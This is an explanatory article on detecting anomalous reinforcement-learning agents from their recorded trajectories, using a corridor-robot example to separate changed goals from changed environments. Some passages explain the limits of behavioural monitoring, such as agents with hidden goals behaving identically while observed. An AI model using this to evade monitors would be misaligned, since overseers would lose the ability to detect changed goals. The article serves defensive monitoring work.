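# Detecting anomalous reinforcement-learning agents from their trajectories when the reward and transition model are unknown

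## The detection problem and what the observer knows

Anomaly detection means finding cases that differ markedly from normal ones. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, each case is a sequence of decisions. An observer has recordings of agents behaving as they should and must pick out agents that behave differently. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of taxi drivers who take detours to raise the fare and faulty robots whose unexpected movements endanger people. In the paper's version of the problem, the observer knows neither what earns the agents reward nor how the environment responds to their actions, and has no recorded misbehaviour to learn from.

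### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step its controller issues one of two commands, "left" or "right". The controller is the agent. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, so the environment includes the robot's wheels as well as the floor. The state is the robot's situation at a given step, here the cell it occupies, and the action is the command. The policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. A normal robot heads for the right-hand end, so its policy puts all or nearly all of the probability on "right".

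The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a good floor, commanding right in cell 2 leads to cell 3 with probability 1. On a slippery floor, it might lead to cell 3 with probability 0.8 and leave the robot in cell 2 with probability 0.2. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Suppose the reward is 1 for the move into cell 5, where the run ends, and 0 for every other move. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state is a sufficient summary of the past, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it.

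The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the discounted sum of its rewards. The state value is this expected sum when the agent starts in a given state and follows its policy. The Q-value is the expected sum when the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. With γ = 0.9, a good floor and a policy of always going right, the values are as follows.

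| Cell | State value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

In cell 1, the command to go left runs the robot into the wall, and it stays put. In every cell, right has the higher Q-value, and the state values increase as the robot advances. Wang and colleagues base their two features of behaviour on these regularities. An observer cannot calculate the table directly, because doing so requires the reward function, the transition model and γ. The observer has only the trajectory (1, right), (2, right), (3, right), (4, right).

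### The formal task

Wang and colleagues write a trajectory τ as a sequence of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_T, a_T) of variable length T. They divide the set C of all such sequences into C_normal, which comes from normal agents, and C_anomaly, which contains everything else. They attribute anomalies to an anomalous intention (the agent pursues a different reward function) or to unexpected dynamics (the environment or the agent's body responds differently from before). In *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning*, a conference abstract of the same work, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) specify that the reward and the transitions are unknown for both groups of agents. The observer sees only sequences from C_normal.

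The observer then has two things to find. One is a feature representation φ, which reduces a trajectory to a short list of numbers. The other is an anomaly score p, which turns those numbers into a single figure, such that

p(φ(τ)) < p(φ(τ′)) for every τ in C_normal and every τ′ in C_anomaly.

The detector must score every anomalous trajectory higher than every normal one. If it does so for a collection of trajectories, a single cut-off separates the two groups with no false alarms or misses.

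The choice of φ limits which anomalies can be detected. Suppose φ is the share of left commands in a trajectory. Normal robots score 0 and a robot heading for the left-hand end scores 1, so φ separates them. But a robot stuck on a slippery floor may record (1, right), (1, right), (1, right), (2, right), and it also scores 0. No choice of p can distinguish this robot from a normal one, because φ omits the positions that show it failed to move.

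One-class detection learns what is normal from normal examples alone and flags whatever does not fit. Engineers use it to monitor helicopter gearboxes, for which they have many recordings of healthy running and few, if any, of catastrophic failure. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) list one-class classification as a family of methods alongside generative models, which estimate how the data are distributed, and reconstruction, which compresses a case and measures how badly the rebuilt version matches it. For trajectories, "one-class" describes the training data, so a detector from any of these families can be one-class. Wang and colleagues also call their method unsupervised, which is fair in that nobody labels anomalies, but somebody still has to vouch that the training trajectories are normal.

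### Why the strict ranking is an ideal

Suppose a second robot earns its reward by blocking a fire door at the right-hand end of the corridor. Its intention is anomalous, but its trajectory is identical to the normal one. Any score computed from the trajectory is therefore the same for both robots, and the strict inequality fails. The formal statement excludes this case only by assuming that the two sets do not overlap, but agents with different goals can behave identically while they are being observed.

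The same difficulty appears in the general theory of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that trains only on samples from the distribution of normal cases and must tell these from anomalous cases at test time. Error-free detection is impossible in general when the two distributions can produce the same cases. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contains a matching impossibility theorem for the space of all pairs of distributions.

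Detection is not guaranteed when the normal and anomalous distributions are separate, either. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner succeeds for every pair of non-overlapping distributions over real-valued data, even if it can draw as many samples as each pair requires. Any finite sample of normal cases is compatible with infinitely many such pairs, which differ in which of the unsampled regions are normal. Detection can be guaranteed under stronger assumptions, for instance that normal and anomalous cases are more than some fixed distance apart. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors work because real data have properties like this. In the corridor, such a gap is easy to believe in for a robot that drives steadily left. It is much less credible for one that hesitates a little more often than usual, since normal robots also stop and back up when somebody is in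 the way.

Flagging the trajectories that are improbable among normal agents is not guaranteed to find anomalies in continuous data, even if the probability density is known exactly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The difficulty is that density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose the observer measures the robot's distance from the right-hand wall in metres, and the density at 0.1 m is six times that at 1 m. Recording the logarithm of the distance instead multiplies each density by the distance itself. The ratio becomes 0.6 to 1, so the position that looked more normal now looks less normal, although the robot's behaviour is unchanged. A detector based on density therefore relies on an assumption about which coordinates matter, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that its designers should state that assumption.

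Wang and colleagues found that the ranking broke down in their own data. For ships off the Australian coast, the features of normal and anomalous tracks were not well separated, which they attribute to the ships having many destinations, travelling at varied speeds and not being confined to roads. The inequality is best treated as a design aim for a detector, with error rates measuring how closely a given detector meets it.

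### What the observer lacks

Four missing resources rule out many of the familiar methods.

- The observer has no rewards, and so cannot train a reference agent by ordinary reinforcement learning or check whether an agent's earnings have dropped since training. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the second test works well where rewards are available, and exclude that case from the problem.
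- There is no simulator and no chance to try out actions, which excludes methods that generate fresh trajectories as they learn. One of them is the driving detector of Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which needs a large number of simulated drives, including drives that end in a hazard.
- The agent's internals are out of reach, so the observer cannot use the activations of its neural network or the uncertainty in its action probabilities as a warning sign.
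- Without labelled anomalies, the observer cannot train an ordinary classifier on examples of both kinds.

An observer can learn part of the unknown transition model from the recordings. Each pair in a trajectory, together with the state that follows, shows what one action did on one occasion. Enough normal runs will show what the command right does in each cell, but they contain almost nothing about left, because normal robots rarely command it. The reward function is harder to infer, because the same recordings fit both a reward for reaching cell 5 and a reward for every move to the right. The observer can learn substitutes for both missing quantities, but these are most reliable where normal agents have already been, and anomalous agents may well go elsewhere.

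The word "online" causes some confusion in this literature. Wang and colleagues call their detector online because it judges a sliding window of recent decisions while the agent is still acting. They call its training offline because it uses stored recordings and never interacts with the environment. The observer can therefore watch an agent live but has no online access during training.

### Judging an agent and judging its surroundings

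Much of the work on anomaly detection in reinforcement learning has an agent check whether its surroundings still resemble those it trained in, which is a different problem from detecting an anomalous agent. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) define the task this way in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, and assume access to data from the agent's training. The check lets the agent switch to a safe behavior, such as parking at the roadside if it is an autonomous car. Nasvytis and colleagues separate sensory anomalies, which corrupt what the agent observes, from what they call semantic anomalies, which alter the transition model. *DEEDEE* (2025) continues this line of work, in which a typical test changes gravity or the mass of the agent's body.

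That problem assumes the agent is working as intended and looks for changes in the environment, whereas the outside observer must also consider that the agent itself may be anomalous. Suppose someone reprograms the corridor robot to seek the left-hand end. A monitor that only compares the effects of commands with their usual effects finds nothing wrong, provided it has data on what the left command normally does, because every command still works. The outside observer, who has only ever seen robots go right, should raise the alarm at once. If the floor is slippery instead, both have something to detect, because the commands have unusual effects and these alter the robot's movements.

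The two problems are easy to confuse. Nasvytis and colleagues note that researchers often use "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" interchangeably, with definitions that sometimes conflict. The formulas are also similar. Müller and colleagues posit two disjoint sets of contexts, which are settings that determine the state space and the transition model, and a score that ranks every context in one set above every context in the other. Their score indicates whether an agent is in a familiar context. Wang and colleagues' definition has almost the same form but uses trajectories instead of contexts, so a change of goal can count as an anomaly. Results on one problem do not automatically carry over to the other, so a reader needs to check which problem a benchmark tests.

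### How the problem took shape

In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to detect anomalies by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Earlier detectors based on reinforcement learning needed someone to define the reward in advance. Oh and Iyengar wanted to detect anomalies that may be intentional, and reasoned that the natural way to understand such behaviour is through the agent's goal. They infer a reward function for each target agent from its past trajectories, and treat new behaviour that earns little reward under that function as potentially anomalous. The method therefore judges each agent against its own past behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues compare agents with a group. It does not require a known transition model, but it generates its own trajectories during training. Bastola and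 colleagues, who reproduced the method for comparison, object that this online interaction is slow and unstable.

Müller and colleagues' 2022 position paper presents no new detector or experiments. Their main criticism is that most existing studies tackled "traditional AD problems in disguise" (AD is anomaly detection), using reinforcement learning merely as a source of data. Some experimenters had added random noise to an agent's observations, swapped in observations from another environment, or turned the images upside down. Such inputs look so different that an off-the-shelf image-recognition model could probably catch them, and the detectors in question examined observations one at a time, ignoring the order of decisions. The criticism is strong because a detector can do well on these tests without having learned anything about how agents behave.

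The paper also sets out six practical requirements for future problems. There should be enough data to model normal behaviour, since normal data are usually easy to collect while anomalous data are scarce or impossible to get. Anomalies should arise from the environment, like road workers who appear only occasionally, and should be too complex to anticipate. Rewards should be unavailable once the agent is deployed, because computing them may take human supervision. Researchers should say whether they train the detector together with the agent or afterwards, and how much of the agent they can see. Detectors should keep false alarms, misses and delay low. Finally, somebody has to decide how to respond to an alarm, for example by switching to a more cautious policy or handing control to a human. Müller and colleagues add that an anomaly need not be dangerous, and that detection only makes it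 possible to check whether it is.

The fourth requirement includes the black-box setting, in which the observer sees states, actions and next states but not the agent's internals. Müller and colleagues give the example of a robot manufacturer that keeps its neural network secret because the network is its selling point. The corridor observer is in the same position, except that Müller and colleagues would let a detector's builders run the trained agent again to collect more normal data.

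In 2024, Wang and colleagues studied the black-box setting without the extra runs, training only on recordings by imitating the normal agents' choices. Their work meets the requirements on scarce anomalies and missing rewards, but only partly meets the one on realistic anomalies. They made their own anomalies by splicing detours into normal routes, substituting random actions and, in two of three datasets, adding random noise to the recorded states, which is close to what Müller and colleagues had objected to.

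Some later papers give the observer more information. Wang, Alpcan and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, assume that the observer knows how an agent moves from one intermediate goal to the next, which they consider realistic for ships and other travellers on long routes. Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, keep the rewards and transition model hidden but give the observer weather records, because a detour that would be suspicious in calm weather may be normal in a storm.

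## Telling a changed goal from a changed environment

Wang and colleagues name two possible causes of an anomaly, anomalous intention and unexpected dynamics, but they ask only for a single anomaly score, which can be high for either reason. An observer can learn more by splitting the probability of a trajectory into two parts, one that depends on the agent's choices and one that depends on the environment's responses.

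### Policy terms and transition terms

The agent starts in some state and chooses an action, the environment responds with a new state, and the agent chooses again. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of these events:

Pr(τ) = b₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here b₀(s₁) is the probability of starting in state s₁. The policy terms π(a | s) come from the agent's policy, and the transition terms P(s′ | s, a) come from the transition model. There are as many transition terms as policy terms if the record includes the state that followed the last action.

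The agent's goal directly affects only the policy terms. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same factorisation to model an observer who infers an agent's goal from its actions. In the version where the agent knows its environment perfectly, the goal appears in the probability of each action but not in the probability of each next state. If the observer can see the states, the transition terms are therefore the same for every candidate goal and cancel when the observer compares goals.

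The start-state term belongs to neither of Wang and colleagues' two causes. A taxi that begins its shift in an unfamiliar district has an unlikely trajectory even if the driver then behaves normally. The detector's designer has to decide whether an unusual start should count as an anomaly.

Products of many probabilities are awkward to compare, but taking logarithms turns them into sums. The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p, measured in nats. An event that was certain has a surprise of 0, and rarer events have higher values. A trajectory's total surprise is the sum of its policy surprise and its transition surprise. Averaging each over the number of steps lets an observer compare trajectories of different lengths.

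### Three robots over 20 steps

To apply this to the robot, we use a much longer corridor and start the robot too far from both ends to reach either within 20 steps. Normal robots command right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05. On this floor, each command works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot slips and stays where it is. We assume the observer has learned these probabilities from normal demonstrations.

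A typical normal robot commands left once and slips twice. A robot with a changed goal earns its reward by patrolling in front of a doorway a few cells to the right. It drives there and then moves back and forth, so it commands left 8 times, and it also slips twice. A third robot, with the normal goal and a faulty wheel, commands left once but slips 9 times.

| Robot | Left commands | Slips | Policy surprise per step | Transition surprise per step |
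|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Changed goal | 8 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Faulty wheel | 1 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.09 |

Each command to go right has a surprise of −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and each command to go left has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The normal robot's average policy surprise is (19 × 0.051 + 2.996) / 20, which is 0.20. The transition figures come from the same calculation, using −ln 0.9 for an obeyed command and −ln 0.1 for a slip.

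A detector can identify the cause by looking at the two averages separately. Their sum is 0.52 for the normal robot, 1.55 for the robot with a changed goal and 1.29 for the robot with a faulty wheel, so a detector that used only the sum would flag both unusual robots without indicating what was wrong with either.

These differences are too large to attribute to chance. If the steps are independent, the probability that a normal robot issues 8 or more left commands in 20 steps is about 3 in a million, and the probability that it slips 9 or more times is about 60 in a million. Smaller departures are harder to detect. A robot with 3 left commands has a policy surprise of 0.49, more than twice the typical value, but about one normal robot in 13 issues 3 or more. Telling whether its policy had changed would require a longer recording.

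Unusually low surprise can also indicate a change. A robot that commands right all 20 times has a policy surprise of only 0.05. If it did so for hundreds of steps, its policy would clearly differ from the normal one, perhaps because it no longer backs up for pedestrians. An alarm that responds only to high surprise would miss this change, so the observer should check whether each average is well above or below its normal value.

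### When a changed environment alters the agent's choices

The robot with the faulty wheel went on issuing its usual commands. An agent that learns about a change in its environment may adapt, because the value of an action depends on what the action leads to. The Q-value of an optimal agent is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the reward, V is the state value and the sum runs over possible next states. A change in either the reward or the transition probabilities can alter which action has the highest Q-value, and so alter the policy.

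Suppose the controller learns that backing up one cell frees the jammed wheel. Its trajectory might then contain 8 left commands and 9 slips, giving a policy surprise of 1.23 and a transition surprise of 1.09. A robot with both a faulty wheel and a new goal could produce the same figures. High policy surprise is therefore weak evidence of a changed goal when transition surprise is also high.

Transition surprise can also stay normal when the environment changes. If a taxi driver hears on the radio that a bridge has closed, the driver takes a longer route on which every road works as usual. The taxi never tries to cross the bridge, so the closure contributes no transition term, and the observer sees only an unusual choice of route.

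The agent may also respond to things that the observer's record leaves out. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour. They point out that an optimal agent in a Markov decision process generally has a single best action in each state, yet observed choices look random. Economists account for this by assuming that the agent sees more than the observer does. For example, the corridor robot may back up whenever somebody blocks its way, while the log shows only the robot's cell and command. On a crowded day, a normal robot might then issue 8 left commands. The crowd is part of the environment, but its effect appears in the policy terms. Logging whether the path was clear would solve this particular problem.

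The split also depends on a record of the commands. If the observer has to infer actions from movement, a slip looks like a decision to stay put, so a faulty wheel raises the policy surprise.

### Goals that prescribe the same actions

A changed goal alters the policy terms only where it leads the agent to act differently. The robot that blocks the fire door therefore has normal expected surprise, however many recordings of the same journey the observer collects. The observer needs recordings of a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, such as a day when the fire door is at the other end.

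*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates this problem to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy. The paper shows how to derive the environment from a policy and its goals. In each case two of the three determine the third, at least in part, but a single policy is not enough to determine the reward function or the transition model fully. An observer needs the optimal policy in each of several environments for the reward function, and the optimal policy for each of several goals for the transition model.

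The observer in Wang and colleagues' problem does not fully know any of the three. Even with unlimited recordings, many reward functions would fit the same policy, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves for a standard model of noisy choice.

### Goals and competence

The argument so far assumes that agents pursue their goals well, but an unusual policy can also come from an agent with a normal goal that plans badly. A common model of imperfect planning is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

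In this model, the log-odds of right over left equal β multiplied by the gap between the two Q-values. A normal robot's odds of 19 to 1 require a product of ln 19, or 2.94. The robot with 8 left commands has odds of 12 to 8, which require a product of 0.41, 86% lower than normal. The robot may value going right much less, or β may have fallen by 86% while the goal stayed the same. The totals in the table are consistent with both explanations.

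Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy and captures everything about how rational or biased the agent is. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that makes the pair fit, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives.

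For a robot that always commands right, all of the following pairs fit:

- a competent planner, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end
- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a penalty for reaching the right-hand end
- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns "right", with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises only the next reward, with a reward of 1 for each right command and 0 for each left command

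Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment, so more data cannot resolve the ambiguity they describe. This ambiguity is worse than the one about the fire door, which observing the agent in new situations can resolve.

Choosing the simplest pair does not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for any pair that fits π becomes a program for π with one short addition, which applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. A few short operations build the last two pairs in the list from π, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that is good at getting what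 it wants from one that wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it.

They also conjecture that the pair people would judge reasonable for a human is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. This is less convincing. It rests mainly on the intricacy of human biases and on disagreement about what is rational, but an intricate planner and reward might still be the shortest way to generate intricate behaviour. Similar reasoning would suggest that scientists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, which few of them would accept. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this conjecture and is damaging without it.

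The observer can still detect anomalies, because calculating policy surprise requires knowing what normal agents do but not why they do it. Rawat and Rust describe a similar distinction in economics between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which recover preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. A detector based on policy surprise is a reduced-form model, but saying that an agent's goal has changed is a structural claim and requires an assumption about how the agent plans.

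Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they encode beliefs about what counts as approximately rational and cannot come from observation alone. In a fleet of robots running the same planning software, we can reasonably assume that the flagged robot plans as well as the others. If its environment and beliefs are also normal, a different policy implies a different reward function. The assumption is riskier for taxi drivers, since some are new to the city.

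A weaker assumption is that planning errors are random. The order of the commands can then distinguish a poor planner from the patrolling robot. A poor planner would scatter its left commands along the whole route, while the patrolling robot goes straight to the doorway and issues them only after it arrives. This test would fail for an agent with a systematic bias, such as one that always underestimates the length of a detour.

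Access to the agent's internals might also help, although the observer in Wang and colleagues' problem has only the agent's decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same decision. Reading her decision procedure could reveal whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, provided the reader knows what its variables refer to.

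### Goals and beliefs

An agent can also have a normal goal and plan well, but be wrong about what its actions do. Suppose a software update swaps the two commands in the controller's internal model, so that it predicts "left" will move the robot to the right. Its goal is still the right-hand end, so it commands "left" and the robot moves away from that end. A controller with correct beliefs and a goal at the left-hand end would do the same. The policy terms are the same in both cases, and so are the transition terms, because each command has its usual effect.

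In the general model of *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, the probability of an action depends on the agent's goal and its belief about the current state, rather than on the actual state. An unusual action may therefore be due to either the goal or the belief.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study false beliefs about the transition model. They suggest that people who seem to act badly may be acting almost optimally according to a mistaken idea of how the world works. An observer who assumes that the person's beliefs are correct will infer the wrong goal. Their method first learns the beliefs from recordings of a person doing tasks with known rewards, by searching for the transition model under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal. The observer can then use this model to infer the person's goal in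 a new task.

Knowing the rewards is not enough if there is only one task, because an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore add two restrictions. They use several tasks with different rewards, so that a single set of beliefs must explain the behaviour in all of them. They also assume that the person expects each action to have an effect that some available action really has. For the corridor robot, this allows a belief that left and right are swapped, but not a belief that "left" causes a jump to the far end.

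In simulations with an artificial user, the estimated beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The second restriction helped when the user's beliefs were similar to the real dynamics. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's goal when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct. It succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried to estimate goals and beliefs together, without any known rewards. This worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

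In a later test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known rewards. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The model that best explained their actions was a slower version of the game. When the software used this model to infer where players were trying to go and adjusted their commands to help them get there, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Asked whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average score of 2.75 out of 7 without assistance and 5.25 with it. The improvement suggests that the estimated beliefs were useful, although the study was small and the belief models for continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable parameters.

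Richens and colleagues offer a related solution for agents that accept instructions. Their procedure gives the agent a series of either-or goals and infers transition probabilities from the options it pursues. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. An operator could use this procedure on a robot, but an observer with only recordings could not, because it requires giving the agent goals.

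How the robot behaves over time may also help distinguish a changed goal from a changed environment. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay fixed during the recordings, but a robot that learns from experience should notice within a few steps that "left" is taking it the wrong way and correct itself. If it continues to the left-hand end and stays there, a changed goal becomes more likely. This does not help with a controller that does not learn while it operates.

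An agent can be unpredictable in a new environment even if its beliefs about the old one are correct. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients under current conditions. Some patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far but disagree about these patients. The treatments succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The AI's choice depends on which model it has, and an observer can't tell that from its past behaviour.

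To tell whether an agent has adapted to a new environment or acquired a new goal, an observer needs to know how a normal agent would have adapted. The medical example shows that past behaviour may be compatible with several answers. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out some decisions under certain conditions, which are easier to satisfy when the new circumstances were common in the old data. The observer also needs to have seen how well each decision turned out, which Wang and colleagues do not allow.

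### Other ways of dividing anomalies

Researchers also divide anomalies in other ways, and similar names can refer to different things. Two of these categories, semantic and sensory anomalies, don't cover a changed goal. Semantic anomalies, as Nasvytis and colleagues define them, alter the transition terms. The effect of a sensory anomaly depends on where the observer gets its data. Suppose dust on a robot's camera makes it misjudge its position. An observer with a separate ceiling camera sees the robot move normally but issue strange commands, so the policy surprise rises. An observer who relies on the robot's own position readings may see it jump between cells in ways no command could cause, which raises the transition surprise.

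*Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes anomalous transition systems from anomalous reward systems. Its detector sends the same kind of input to many systems and looks for any that respond unusually. In one example, the systems are robots receiving electrical signals, and a robot with faulty hardware moves differently from the rest. In another, they are users of a recommender system, and malicious users try to corrupt the recommendations by clicking on items that most people would ignore. The clicks are the rewards, so an anomalous reward is an unusual response that the detector must be able to see. This makes the paper's distinction different from the one between anomalous intention and unexpected dynamics.

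A malicious user has an unusual goal. If the observer treated the user as the agent and the clicks as actions, the same behaviour would appear in the policy terms. Readers should check which party the researchers treat as the agent before comparing results.

Unlike passive observation, Wang, Liu and colleagues' approach rules out unusual commands as the cause of unusual movements, because the detector chooses the inputs. An operator could test a suspect robot the same way, by disconnecting its controller and sending it a fixed series of commands. If it slips more than other robots on the same floor, the fault is in its body.

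*Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) distinguishes policy anomalies from reward anomalies. Its example is a small drone that moves between four locations, one of which is a charging station. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%. The drone should move clockwise 10% of the time. In the policy anomaly, a navigation fault makes it move clockwise 90% of the time. In the reward anomaly, an engine fault makes it use an extra 2% of the battery on half of all steps.

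The detector compares the energy used since the last charge with the expected amount at the drone's current location. It needs very little memory because the drone keeps a running total instead of a full log. But the total is a sum of rewards, so the method requires the reward signal that Wang and colleagues' observer lacks. It also gives the same kind of alarm for the navigation fault and the engine fault. Average energy use rises from about 1.1% per move to about 1.9% with the navigation fault and 2.1% with the engine fault, and Zhang and colleagues found that the estimated probability of an anomaly became high in both cases. They present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that simple rules would outperform it on their tests.

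Neither of the drone's faults changes its goal. The engine fault is physical and would appear in the transition terms if the state included the battery level. The navigation fault alters the drone's choices. "Reward anomaly" therefore means a changed goal if the reward defines the agent's goal, but a changed measurement if the reward is a quantity such as battery use.

### What an operator should do

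The first response to an anomaly may be to stop the agent or limit what it can do, whatever the cause, but the repair depends on whether the goal or the environment changed.

If transition surprise is high, the operator should check where the slips occur and which robots slip. If every robot slips in the same few cells, the likely cause is the floor. If only one robot slips, and it does so everywhere, the likely cause is its wheel. The robot may be able to continue at a lower speed until somebody fixes the problem, since there is no sign that its goal has changed. If the change is permanent, such as a new floor covering, the operator should collect new normal demonstrations and retrain the detector.

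If only policy surprise is high, repairing the robot's body will not help, and if the robot has a harmful goal, a repair would make it more effective at pursuing that goal. The operator should check whether anybody has altered the controller's software, instructions or reward settings. The operator should also keep the flagged trajectories out of the detector's training data, because otherwise the next version will learn to treat them as normal.

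Before concluding that the goal has changed, the operator should rule out ordinary explanations, such as a crowd, a closed route or a dirty camera. A controller that has started to plan badly may need its previous software restored. One with a wrong internal model of what its commands do needs that model corrected, or an interface that translates its commands, as in the Lunar Lander study. To test for a wrong model, the operator can instruct the robot to go to a marked cell. If it accepts the instruction but sets off in the wrong direction, swapped commands are a more likely explanation than a new goal.

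If both kinds of surprise are high, it makes sense to repair the wheel or floor first and then keep watching the robot. A robot that was only compensating for the fault should return to its normal commands once it has had time to adjust. If the unusual commands continue after the slipping stops, the operator has more reason to examine the controller.

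## Preparing normal trajectories

Before training a detector, researchers have to convert raw recordings into states and actions and decide which recordings count as normal. If this preparation removes a departure from normal behavior, no later model can detect it. Wang and colleagues used the first three datasets below, and Oh and Iyengar used the last two.

| Dataset | Agents | State | Action |
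|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | Taxis inside the Second Ring Road of Chengdu, China | Cell in a 50 by 50 grid | Move to the next cell |
| AIS | Cargo ships and tankers in Bass Strait, Australia | Latitude, longitude and speed | North, east, south, west or stationary |
| LunarLander | A trained agent landing a simulated spacecraft | Position and motion of the craft | Thruster command |
| GeoLife | People carrying GPS devices, mostly in Beijing | Position, origin and elapsed time | Velocity |
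| Porto | Taxis in Porto, Portugal | Position, origin and elapsed time | Velocity |

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Only the LunarLander trajectories come from a reinforcement-learning agent. The others record people, who may not be maximising any fixed reward.

### Encoding states and actions

The choice of state determines which situations the detector treats as the same. If the corridor robot's state is only its cell, a command to move right in cell 3 always looks normal. If the state also includes the elapsed time, as in Oh and Iyengar's encoding, the detector can register that the robot took 40 steps to reach the cell instead of 2.

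Reducing ship courses to five actions discards most of the information about direction. If each direction covers a quarter of the compass, courses of 50° and 130° both count as east, yet two ships that follow them for 100 km from the same point end up almost 130 km apart. The detector can pick up this difference only later, from the ships' positions. A turn from 44° to 46°, however, changes the recorded action from north to east.

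A grid hides small detours in a similar way. Suppose the 50 by 50 grid covers an area 10 km across, so each cell is 200 m wide. A taxi driving east turns off its street, goes 100 m north, follows a parallel street for one block and comes 100 m back south. This adds 200 m to the trip, but if the taxi stays within the same row of cells, it passes through the same cells as on the direct route. The extra time may add records in those cells, but so would a traffic jam. The detours that Wang and colleagues created for their tests added 20 grid steps, so their results provide little evidence about detours this small.

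Cells 50 m wide could reveal the detour, but the grid would then have 40,000 cells instead of 2,500. Each cell would have a sixteenth as many records on average, and GPS errors would more often put a taxi in the wrong cell. *Grid and Road Expressions Are Complementary for Trajectory Representation Learning* (2024) compares cells of 50, 100 and 200 m. Larger cells smooth out irregular GPS points, which helps in finding similar trajectories, but they lose timing information, which makes travel times harder to estimate. The paper uses 100 m as a compromise.

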